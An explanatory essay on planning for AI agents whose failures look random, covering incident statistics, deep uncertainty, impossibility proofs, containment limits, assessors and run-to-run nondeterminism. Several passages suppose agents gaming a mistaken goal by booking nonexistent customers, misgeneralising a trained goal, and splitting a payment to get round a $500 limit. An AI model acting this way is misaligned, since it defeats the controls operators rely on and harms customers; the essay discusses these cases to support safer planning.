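# Planning for AI systems whose behaviour cannot be predicted in changing environments

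## What a planner needs to know about a system that cannot be predicted

Planning for an unpredictable AI system means deciding in advance on staff, checks, limits and repairs without knowing what the system will get wrong next. Anyone who runs AI agents faces this problem. Agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks on their own, such as reading messages, operating other software, changing records and sending payments. Their failures can look random. Insurers, structural engineers and flood planners faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, and most of the useful concepts come from them.

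Suppose an operator runs one agent at 200 sites. A site is any place where the agent acts, physical or digital, such as a shop, an office, an account or a server. The agent does 5,000 tasks a month at each site, or 1,000,000 in total. About 200 of these, or one in 5,000, end in an incident, meaning that the agent does something the operator did not want and has to respond to. After a year, the operator still cannot name the site of the next incident. It can still plan, because it can be almost certain that there will be an incident somewhere tomorrow.

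### Five questions inside one

The question of whether an agent is predictable combines at least five separate questions: whether incidents will occur, how often, where, what kind they will be, and how severe. An operator can have a good answer to any one of these without being able to answer the rest.

If incidents happen independently and are equally likely at all 200 sites, the count at each site follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare independent events, with an average of one a month. In a given month, roughly 74 sites will have no incident, another 74 will have one, 37 will have two and 16 will have three or more. The next month's numbers will be similar, but the sites in each group will be different. The monthly total will fall between about 172 and 228 in 19 months out of 20, and a day without any incident will come about once in 800 days. The operator can therefore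 expect incidents and estimate how many there will be, but can't usefully predict which sites will have them.

A planner can know one thing about future incidents without knowing the others. If the agent has permission to issue refunds at only one site, every wrong refund will happen there, even if no one knows how many there will be. If the agent can access only calendars, the operator knows what kind of incident to expect (a wrong booking) at all 200 sites. A spending limit of $500 per task caps the direct loss from a bad payment without any forecast. Even when the rate of an incident is known, the planner may not know whether one will happen in a given period. A kind of incident that happens once in ten million tasks has only about a 10 percent chance of happening in the next month.

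### Chance and ignorance

Engineers divide what the operator cannot foresee into two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that remains even for someone who knows the process, while epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more evidence could reduce. Walker (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, attributes the first to natural variability within a system and the second to lack of knowledge.

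Whether an incident is attributed to chance or ignorance depends partly on who is looking. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. An operator who has only the monthly counts must treat where incidents occur as chance. An engineer who reads the logs and notices that half of the incidents involve scanned documents has found that much of this apparent chance was ignorance, even though the agent has not changed. Whether to investigate depends on how much work it would take and how much harm it would prevent. If the search would take an engineer six months and prevent ten trivial incidents, the operator may as well go on treating them as chance.

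Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed in practice. Their example is wind loads on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical data, so their description of the chance rests on limited knowledge and improves as the data accumulate. The operator's "about 200 a month" is the same sort of estimate.

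Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that ignorance can make random events depend on one another. Suppose the operator has just installed a new version of the agent and thinks it equally likely to cause 100 incidents a month or 300. The expected number is still 200. At a single site, the added doubt raises the standard deviation of the monthly count (its typical distance from the average) only from 1 to about 1.1. For the total over all sites, it raises the standard deviation from 14 to about 101. Spreading the agent over many sites averages out chance variation but not the operator's ignorance, because any mistake about the agent applies at all 200 sites together. One month of counting is enough to remove this kind of ignorance, since 100 incidents are easy to tell from 300.

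### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) makes a related distinction in economics. It uses "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. Knight's remedy for risk was to group cases together. A shopper cannot say what he will want next month, but a producer who serves many shoppers can predict their wants fairly well. The operator can plan for the group as the producer does, but a site manager, like the shopper, has only a single case. The manager knows that the event has a 63 percent chance of happening at the site this month, which is of little use for planning.

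Knight also recognised that grouping has limits. Statistics are only as good as the classification behind them, so if the 200 sites are really two different sorts of site, the average may describe neither. He made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. An incident that could close the operator's business belongs in that class, even if the other 199 were harmless. But he thought that even true uncertainties show some regularity when people group them by almost any common element. An operator could therefore check whether the number of new kinds of incident per month is fairly steady, even though nobody can describe next month's new kind.

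Planners have since replaced the two categories with a scale. In the version Walker uses, planners at Level 1 admit that they are not certain but do not measure by how much; at most they vary a model's inputs slightly and see whether the answer changes. Level 2 covers uncertainty that statistics can describe adequately, such as with a forecast and a margin of error. At Level 3 planners can list several plausible futures but cannot attach probabilities to them, and at Level 4 they know only that they do not know. *Deep Uncertainty* (Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013) has five levels because it separates futures that planners can at least rank by likelihood from those they can only list.

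A planner should grade the uncertainty of each of the operator's five questions separately instead of giving the whole deployment one grade. Walker and colleagues likewise define their levels by what people know about four separate things: the future world, the system, its outcomes, and the weight that each party gives to those outcomes. While conditions hold, the operator can estimate the monthly total statistically. For the effect of the next model version, the operator can list the possibilities and perhaps rank them. An incident of a kind that nobody has imagined is at the most uncertain end of the scale.

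The term that planners now use most for the hard end of the scale is deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of policies whose effects reach decades ahead, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the models that describe how the main forces at work relate to one another;
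- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

An operator can face disagreements about what causes incidents, how likely they are, and which outcomes matter most. One engineer thinks that odd documents cause the incidents, and another thinks that the agent would fail as often on ordinary ones. The agent's supplier and the site managers cannot agree on how likely the next version is to double the incident rate. A clinic minds one leaked record more than a hundred missed appointments, while a hairdresser minds the missed appointments more, and no forecast could settle that difference in priorities.

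Randomness is different from deep uncertainty. A roulette wheel is random, but everybody agrees on the model, the odds and what a win is worth, so a casino can plan around it. A program that gives the same output every time can still be deeply uncertain if nobody understands it. The policy analyst Quade, whom Walker and colleagues quote, wrote that "stochastic uncertainties are therefore among the least of our worries". That seems about right for an agent with a steady rate of small incidents.

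Knight partly accepts the objection that a person can always put a number on an opinion, since somebody who faces a single decision does turn a hunch into odds and then treats them like any others. The operator can write down "30 percent" for a doubled rate, but if the supplier writes down 2 percent, somebody has to decide who pays for the extra staff. Lempert and colleagues address this problem with robust decisionmaking, which looks for plans that do reasonably well across many plausible futures.

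### Why the environment will not hold still

The arithmetic so far applies only if next month resembles this one, and for an AI agent it may not. The agent's inputs change, as when shops send it returns instead of orders in January. Its tools change too. For example, a software company renames a field in its booking form, and the agent starts to fill in the wrong one. Users learn what the agent will accept, and some learn how to exploit it. Other agents also arrive, so a message that used to come from a supplier's clerk now comes from the supplier's AI system.

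The agent's own actions also change its environment. If it always books the earliest free slot, the calendars fill from the front, and after some weeks most of its tasks are awkward requests for the few remaining hours. A record it files wrongly on Monday becomes part of its input on Thursday. The rate from the first month of operation may therefore be a poor basis for the operator's forecasts, because the agent has since changed the conditions.

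Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* names constant change as one of three sources of deep uncertainty, along with the intrinsic limits to prediction in complex systems and the differing perspectives of the people involved. But some change is predictable, such as the January returns that come every year. The difficulty depends on how fast conditions change compared with how fast the operator can learn, and this differs from question to question. The operator can re-estimate the overall rate every month. An incident that happens once in ten million tasks appears only about once in ten months, so collecting five cases to study takes about four years, by which time the agent, its tools and its users will probably all be different. Walker and colleagues point out that new knowledge can also increase uncertainty, by showing that a process is more complicated than anyone had thought.

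### Four kinds of plan

Lempert (2025) warns in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that expert advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions when conditions are complex and deeply uncertain. Since analysts cannot predict what will happen, Walker would have them ask instead which of today's actions are likely to serve best. Applying this rule to everything would rule out useful predictions, such as the operator's monthly total. A more careful approach is to ask which predictions each plan needs.

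Walker sorts plans by their aim: resistance (prepare for the worst case), resilience (recover quickly from whatever happens), static robustness (reduce vulnerability in as many conditions as possible) and dynamic robustness (change the plan as conditions change). Sorting plans by what the planner has to know gives four slightly different types. A fixed schedule lists actions and dates, which people then follow. A list of contingencies pairs each foreseen event with a response. An adaptive plan states beforehand what people will watch and how they will change the plan in response to each observation. A general capacity to respond is a stock of people, money, backups and powers not tied to any particular event. All four make sense only if incidents will occur, since otherwise the money would be better spent elsewhere. They differ in what else the planner has to know.

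| Plan | How often? | Where? | What kind? | How bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Needed in advance | Needed in advance, if the schedule assigns places | Roughly | Not needed |
| List of contingencies | Not needed | Not needed | Needed in advance | Roughly, to set priorities |
| Adaptive plan | Learned during operation | Not needed | Enough to know what to count | A limit on the early incidents |
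| General capacity | The total only | Not needed | Not needed | An upper limit |

In the example, a fixed schedule does badly if it sends people to particular places. If auditors visit ten sites every working day, they cover all 200 in a month. Each site then has an auditor present on one day in thirty, so auditors will be at the right site on the right day for about one incident in thirty, or seven a month. A fixed schedule works well if it instead puts the same number of people on duty every day, because that depends only on the total number of incidents, not on where they happen. However, such a schedule is vulnerable to changing conditions. Walker notes that the performance of a plan tuned to one most likely future can deteriorate very quickly after small deviations from it.

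A list of contingencies can include only what its compilers thought of. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, makes this point about decision theory in general. Decision theory's standard tool is a table with a row for each available action, a column for each way the world might turn out, and a consequence in every cell. Somebody must identify every contingency that matters before anyone can apply a rule for choosing a row. In roulette, the slots in the wheel supply the columns, but a planner has no such ready-made list for an agent with access to email, files and payments.

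Planners can partly work around unpredictability by starting from the outcomes they need to avoid, which Helgeson illustrates with a stylised study of Boston's water supply. Instead of starting with a climate forecast, the analysts set a standard, a 95 percent chance of meeting demand in any year, and worked backwards to the combinations of rainfall and temperature under which the existing reservoirs would miss it. This gave them two categories, in effect "too dry" and "wet enough". An operator could likewise sort incidents by whether site staff can undo them within the hour, whatever their cause. These two categories cover even incidents that nobody has thought of. But, as Helgeson says of simple divisions in general, each category groups together very different outcomes. An incident that takes two hours to undo falls into the same category as one that nobody can ever undo, so the operator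 still needs some idea of how bad incidents can get.

An adaptive plan requires less foresight at the start. In Walker's version, planners write a basic plan, work out how it might fail, choose quantities to monitor, and prepare actions to take if one of them reaches a critical level, called the trigger. The operator can begin without knowing the rate of wrong payments and withdraw the agent's permission to pay if the count goes too high. This works only if a monitored quantity reveals the problem and the operator survives the incidents it learns from. It doesn't protect against a failure that happens once in ten months and closes the business, because nothing would prompt the operator to adapt in time.

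That leaves general capacity, the nearest of the four to what Walker calls resilience, which accepts some short-term harm and concentrates on recovery. People on call, recent backups and a switch that stops the agent at any site are as useful at site 14 as at site 163, so it matters little that the operator doesn't know where an incident will happen. But the monthly total is not quite enough to decide how much capacity is needed. Two hundred incidents spread over a month come to about seven a day. A common cause (a single event or defect that produces incidents at many sites at once, such as a faulty update) could bring all 200 in one morning, and a team that handles seven a day would not cope. An operator who has stopped trying to predict where incidents will happen still has to find out whether they will come singly or together.

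## Whether prediction is impossible in principle

Several writers have argued that nobody can predict an advanced AI system, and some offer proofs. Each proof rules out only a particular kind of prediction, and a planner mostly needs other kinds. If the proofs ruled out all prediction, the operator could stop collecting figures and put all its money into general capacity.

### A proof about smarter agents

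Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, and it works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
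2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict the system would do.
3. Anyone who makes the same decisions as the system is as smart as the system.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so nobody can predict its decisions.

An example from chess makes the idea plausible. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, points out that anyone who could predict every move of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it by making those moves.

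The proof applies only to predicting all of a system's decisions. A weak chess player can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being able to play like one. The subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* makes this scope explicit, as it includes the phrase "Accurately Predicting All Actions". Yampolskiy also grants that statistical analysis can do better than random, though he thinks there is a general limit on how well it can do. The four steps of the proof don't affect the operator's estimate of 200 incidents a month or the $500 limit on a bad payment.

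Whether a person can predict an agent's decision also depends on what tools they may use. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the designers of a superhuman chess program lose the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". An engineer who has a copy of an agent and its exact input can run the copy, with any random choices fixed, and learn the decision before the real agent acts, without becoming any smarter. In practice the operator can rarely do this, because nobody knows what a customer will write tomorrow, but the missing knowledge is about the customer rather than the agent.

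Most of the operator's incidents are mistakes by the agent. A clerk who has noticed that the agent confuses two date formats can predict a wrong booking without being able to do the agent's job. Yampolskiy also cites the point that even a system less capable than a person may surprise people if it searches among options they have trouble handling. That seems true, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

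*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay that builds on Yampolskiy's work, tries to extend the proof to smaller differences in ability. It assumes that a more intelligent agent has a better model of its environment. It argues that predicting the agent means predicting what its model will lead it to do, so a worse model would have to reproduce a better one, which is a contradiction. But a model that is worse overall can still be better on the point that matters. A site manager may know less than the agent about almost everything, but if the manager knows that the clinic closes on Wednesday afternoons and the agent doesn't, the manager can predict which bookings will go wrong.

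In an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no simple algorithm can predict whether an intelligent system's choices will be safe. They assume that no such system can know for certain how its own deliberation will end before it has deliberated. If the algorithm existed, the system could run it on itself and know the result early. They admit that they have no proof of this assumption, only its intuitive appeal. They also concede that the argument does not apply to probabilistic predictions, since people routinely predict their own choices with fair confidence (their example is not having ice cream for dinner). This limits the argument's relevance to operators, who deal almost entirely in probabilities.

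### Predictable results from unpredictable actions

A person can sometimes predict the outcome of a process more confidently than any step in it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for either. He still expects Kasparov to win. He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. To do so, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where the journey starts.

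Arbital makes this point more precise with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks its own move at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations of both programs for each move, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to play badly. This is because a move the observer thought unlikely is probably a strong one they had missed if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a bad one if RandomBlue does. Knowing a system's goal therefore gives the observer information about the result that the probabilities for its next move do not contain. Arbital allows an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play and can predict the moves too.

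A system doesn't need intelligence to produce predictable results. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that he could predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C, but not when the heating would switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. Another, commenting on a 2012 rerun of the essay, observed that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but about half of many tosses will be heads.

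The coin and the thermostat are predictable for different reasons. The operator's estimate of 200 incidents a month is like the coin, because it relies on many small chances averaging out. The agent isn't aiming for that number, so the average may change if the inputs change. A forecast that the agent will get a customer booked somehow is more like the thermostat, because an agent that pursues a goal can work around a full calendar or a renamed field. That forecast can therefore stay accurate through changes that would make an estimated rate wrong.

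A prediction based on a system's goal is only as good as the forecaster's knowledge of that goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a robot that learns in training to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its designers think it has learned to solve labyrinths. Outside, with access to paint, it starts to paint the ground red, because it had learned to prefer red ground. They conclude that anyone who claims to know a trained system's goals has already assumed the prediction those goals were supposed to justify. This objection is serious for a new system in a new place, but weaker where there is a long record, because a forecaster can then predict from past behaviour without knowing the goal. The operator has a year of records covering 12 million tasks, which is good evidence about tasks of the same sort.

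### One procedure for all programs

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, looks like a more serious obstacle to prediction. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as "never sends a payment to the wrong account". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give an informal version of the reasoning. Suppose somebody has built a perfect checker, which labels any program "safe" or "unsafe". An adversary then writes a program that runs the checker on its own code, makes a bad payment if the label is "safe", and behaves perfectly if the label is "unsafe". The checker is wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

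*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) used limits of this sort to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument does not rule out practical work on safety. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) goes further and disputes how far Rice's theorem applies to traits such as being contained or moral.

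The simplest reply comes from Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are otherwise pessimists. By the same reasoning, no general method can decide whether any given program will behave like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They need grounds for trusting only the program they are building, and the operator likewise has only one agent to judge. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a highly intelligent system can probably run arbitrary programs, which a calculator cannot, so they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims such a system is safe.

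Limits on time and size remove the theoretical obstacle. If a program must stop within a fixed number of steps and can be in only a fixed number of states, checking every case would in principle show what it does. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) describes this as the foundation of bounded model checking, which engineers use to verify hardware and software. The difficulty is the number of cases, since an input of L bits can take 2^L forms. A message of 38 characters, at eight bits each, has more than 10^90 possible forms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of states to about 2^80, which is the number of possible messages of ten characters.

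They also warn that loops bring the problem back. A language model produces one answer and stops, if only because its developers cap the length. An agent calls the model repeatedly until the task is done, and nothing guarantees that it will ever be done. They propose a counter that forces the whole agent to stop after a set number of steps. For systems that always stop, they propose a filter, a separate program that checks each output before it takes effect and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The filter works without anyone having to predict the agent, but its weak point is writing the rule. The operator's $500 limit, a crude filter of this kind, would let through a wrong refund of $40.

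In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that such restrictions only move the difficulty elsewhere. He accepts that exhaustive search can determine whether any one fixed, finite system has a given safety property. But in the worst case the search would take far too long on any computer, as it would for chess, and no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems. He also argues that, for some safety properties and some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell in advance, for every program that rewrites itself, whether the modified version will keep its predecessor's safety status. He concludes that a certificate can be guaranteed to last only for a system that has stopped changing what it does.

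This result is also about all programs, and Gumbau Mezquita says it doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Somebody can check the new version separately, although he points out that if the check comes after the change, the new system will already be acting before it is checked. The operator can avoid this with a supplier's update by testing it before any site receives it. The operator can't do the same with an agent that revises its own instructions between tasks, which is a good reason not to allow those revisions.

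### Processes without shortcuts

Some processes can be predicted without following every step. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over every minute, it will be heads up after 100 minutes, because 100 is even. Yampolskiy cites Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the complex behaviour of some programs has no such shortcut. To find out what such a program does at step 1,000, one has to run the 999 steps before it.

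An operator can still run the program, and with enough machines could put a copy of the agent through a month's worth of test tasks in a day. But the operator can't copy the customers, suppliers and other agents that the deployed agent will meet, so the test covers only the program's side of the process.

Yampolskiy quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable at a coarser level of description. They studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules about their neighbours, and built simpler automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour without the small-scale details. For the operator, the wording of one reply is a small detail and the monthly number of complaints is a coarse feature. The finding shows only that coarse features can be predictable, so the operator has to check from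 its own records whether the number of complaints is.

### How far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. Suppose the error doubles at each step and a forecast is worthless once the error reaches 1. A forecast with a starting error of e is then useful for log₂(1/e) steps. If the starting error is one millionth, that is about 20 steps. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to one billionth, adds only about 10 steps.

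| Growth of the error per step | Useful steps from one millionth | Useful steps from one billionth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 20 | 30 |
| Grows by 10 percent | 145 | 217 |

Seeing further ahead by measuring more precisely therefore takes a lot of effort, and it is often easier to measure again. If the error doubles at each step and a new measurement brings it back to one millionth every ten steps, it never gets much above one thousandth. Weather forecasters work this way, with new observations every day, and this is a reason for an operator to check its agents often instead of studying them once in great depth.

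The horizon also limits predictions of the exact path, but not necessarily of the averages. No one can say whether it will rain in a given town on a particular day three months away, but almanacs list the town's average January rainfall. Nobody can tell from the arithmetic whether an AI agent at work is chaotic in the strict sense. Repeated attempts at the same task often produce different results, and a small early difference, such as which appointment slot the agent offers first, can change the rest of the conversation and the final calendar. But some differences disappear. If a customer turns down the first slot and the agent offers another, both paths may end in the same appointment.

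### Why a more capable system may need finer prediction

Even if people can make useful predictions about AI systems, those predictions may not be accurate enough. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that the more capable an agent is, the more accurately its developers must predict its goal. Training gives an agent a goal that only approximates what people want. A weak agent doesn't pursue this goal effectively enough for the difference to matter. A stronger agent finds more ways to score well on it, including ways that conflict with what people want, and past some point scoring higher makes the outcome worse for them.

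Suppose the operator's agent has learned to maximise the share of appointment slots that are full. A weak agent with this mistaken goal sends reminders, but a more capable one learns to commit fraud by filling the slots with customers who don't exist.

More severe incidents also make it harder to confirm that the incident rate is tolerable. If the operator can bear an average loss of $1,000 a month and each incident costs $10, it can tolerate 100 incidents a month, and it will soon know whether the actual rate is above or below that. If a more powerful agent can cause a loss of $100,000 in one incident, the tolerable rate falls to one incident in 100 months, or one in 100 million tasks. The operator then has to confirm a rate at which it would expect to wait more than eight years for a single incident.

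Because the stakes are high, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would accept probabilistic predictions only if somebody could prove that the error stays within a set margin, and they see no reliable way to do that for the kinds of system likely to have general intelligence. This standard is far too demanding for missed appointments but seems reasonable for an incident that closes the business. An operator that can't meet it can still restrict what the agent is able to do, so that less precise predictions are enough. However, a capable agent may find ways around such restrictions. For example, an agent with a $500 limit per task might split a $5,000 payment into ten tasks.

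### Predicting success instead of behaviour

Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, agree that anticipating every step of an AI system is impractical, and often undesirable, since people use such systems partly to get results they could not have produced themselves. They propose a research programme on predicting "validity indicators" instead. These are measurable outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct or a journey ends safely.

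The paper illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5 percent. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, while two others have no pattern that a simple model can find. The average gives no reason to prefer one car to another, but the owner of the car that struggles on winding roads can avoid them. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions under which a system should work well enough its validity envelope. Before relying on an envelope, they require that expected performance inside it reaches a chosen minimum and that the predictor's error there stays below a chosen maximum.

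They distinguish three sources of predictions:

- people, who may hold back a request that they expect to fail or reject a result that looks wrong;
- the system itself, through its own estimates of confidence;
- a separate predictive model, often called an assessor, which learns from past results which tasks the system gets right.

Each way of predicting a system's errors has drawbacks. In tests of language models, people's ratings of a question's difficulty predicted well whether the model would answer it correctly, but people made poor use of their sense of difficulty when they tried to spot errors. A system's confidence estimates can be good, but further training on human preferences has made them worse, and they are available only once the system runs. An assessor can make predictions before the system runs, but somebody has to collect the results it learns from.

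Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability relative to a chosen family of predictors, as the lowest average error any of them can reach within a given budget of data and computing power. In simplified symbols, Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], where p̂ is the predicted probability of each outcome, v is the actual outcome and S is a penalty for the difference. One such penalty is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Some error may remain whatever the budget. For a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the best possible forecast for heads is 0.7, and its average Brier score is 0.21. In terms of the earlier distinction, this remaining error is due to chance, and a larger budget can remove only error due to ignorance.

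Attempts to predict when AI systems will succeed have had encouraging but modest results. In a competition in which AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena, forecasting the most common result every time gave a Brier score, a measure of forecast error, of 0.453. Using each agent's own success rate reduced it to 0.176. A model given the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and position scored 0.154. In another experiment, an assessor estimated the chance that versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would succeed at data-formatting tasks. Rejecting tasks with an estimated chance below 1 percent avoided 46 percent of the failures and lost only 1.5 percent of the correct answers.

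Those GPT-3 models failed on between 31 and 48 percent of the tasks, so the assessor had plenty of failures to learn from. The operator's agent has an incident in only one task out of 5,000. A forecast of "1 in 5,000" for every task would have an excellent Brier score of about 0.0002, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which tasks to check. A useful assessor would have to identify the riskier tasks. If it flagged 2 percent of the tasks and these contained half of the incidents, one in 200 of the 20,000 flagged tasks would go wrong, compared with one in 9,800 of the rest. People could review the flagged tasks, but they would find nothing wrong in 199 out of 200. The reviews may be worthwhile for tasks that involve payments but not for tasks that involve haircuts.

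A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so Zhou and colleagues want buyers and developers to weigh predictability against performance. In the arena competition, one of the stronger agents was much harder to predict than a weaker one, and they suggest that a user might reasonably prefer the weaker. Their programme doesn't resolve the argument about capable agents with slightly wrong goals, because an assessor is trained on past results, which don't include strategies the agent has yet to invent. It does work for the ordinary failures that make up most of the operator's 200.

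### What the arguments mean for the five planning questions

On whether incidents will occur, Rice's theorem and the self-prediction argument show only that no universal checker can guarantee there will be none. The operator wasn't relying on such a guarantee, because it expects an incident tomorrow.

Arguments that prediction is impossible apply most strongly to predicting where failures will occur. Yampolskiy's proof rules out predicting every action of an agent smarter than the predictor, computational irreducibility means there is no shortcut to finding an exact sequence of events, and chaos limits how far ahead particular events can be forecast. An assessor can still indicate which tasks or sites are riskier than average.

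Yampolskiy's proof applies to predicting what kind of incident will occur when an agent is capable enough to find strategies that nobody has thought of. It doesn't apply to kinds of incident that the operator has made impossible, such as a wrong payment by an agent that has access only to calendars. The argument for finer prediction matters most for how severe incidents can be, which is also where the operator has the most reason to set limits outside the agent and check that they hold.

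None of the impossibility arguments rules out estimating how often incidents happen. The operator can count incidents, but whether last month's count helps predict next month's depends on what causes them.

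## Finding out why the behaviour looks random

Two hundred incidents a month can come from chance, from a defect that nobody has found, or from a few bad sites. Each cause needs a different plan, but the monthly total is the same in all three cases. The operator can tell them apart by repeating the failed tasks exactly, changing one condition at a time, comparing the sites, and looking for causes that affect many sites at once.

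### Repeating the same task

The operator starts with the tasks that ended in last month's 200 incidents. For each task, it sets up a test copy that can't send real payments, restores the calendar, records and messages to their earlier state, and runs the agent 30 times. That makes 6,000 runs, compared with a million tasks in an ordinary month. Developers use a similar method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to real past conversations.

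If every task carries the same 1-in-5,000 risk, the 6,000 runs will produce about one failure. If the agent gets a task wrong in all 30 runs, the incident looked random only because nobody knew the agent can't do that task. If the agent gets a task wrong in six of the 30 runs, its risk of failure on that task is about 20 percent. For each such task that ended in an incident, about four others with the same risk went well and don't appear in the incident log, so 200 such incidents would mean about 1,000 risky tasks a month.

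Tasks that fail every time need a repair, or a person to do them, because retrying gives the same wrong result. For tasks that fail only sometimes, the operator can compare several attempts. If a task has a 20 percent risk of failure and the attempts fail independently, taking the majority of three reduces the risk to about 10 percent. If the risk is 80 percent, the same vote raises it to about 90 percent. Voting has to happen before the agent acts, so the operator might have the agent draft each payment three times and send it only if the drafts match.

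When a failure never recurs, the task itself probably doesn't need fixing, and the operator has to plan for the overall failure rate. But 30 clean runs don't prove that a task is safe, because a task with a 10 percent risk of failure on each run will still succeed on all 30 about 4 percent of the time.

### Why the same request gets different answers

Some variation between runs is deliberate. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same request should get the same answer.

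In practice, the same input often doesn't produce the same output, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. A machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. According to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), the order changes between runs because servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the calculations can differ slightly with the batch size. The agent's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service. These tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and everything after that token may change too.

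*The Unseen Variable* describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab gave a version of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this fix slows LMSYS's own serving software by an average of 34.35 percent, compared with the 61.5 percent slowdown in Thinking Machines Lab's post. The LMSYS software also accepts a fixed seed for each request, which makes even the deliberate random draws repeatable.

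Repeatable answers help an engineer reproduce an incident, but they don't make the agent more reliable. Suppose a certain sort of request goes wrong 10 percent of the time. With repeatable answers, each exact wording either always fails or never does, but about one wording in ten may still fail, and nobody knows beforehand which. The failures now depend on the wording instead of varying between runs, which is an improvement only if somebody then studies the wordings.

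### How consistent agents are

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the study used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

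Their twelve metrics cover four things: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules, and how badly). The metric closest to the operator's replay test is outcome consistency. For a task with an observed success rate p̂, the score is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the agent has behaved the same way every time. With only five runs the score flatters the agent a little, since even a task that comes out like a fair coin toss scores 0.2 on average. An earlier version of the formula contained a mistake that gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so the low figures that circulated with the preprint are out of date.

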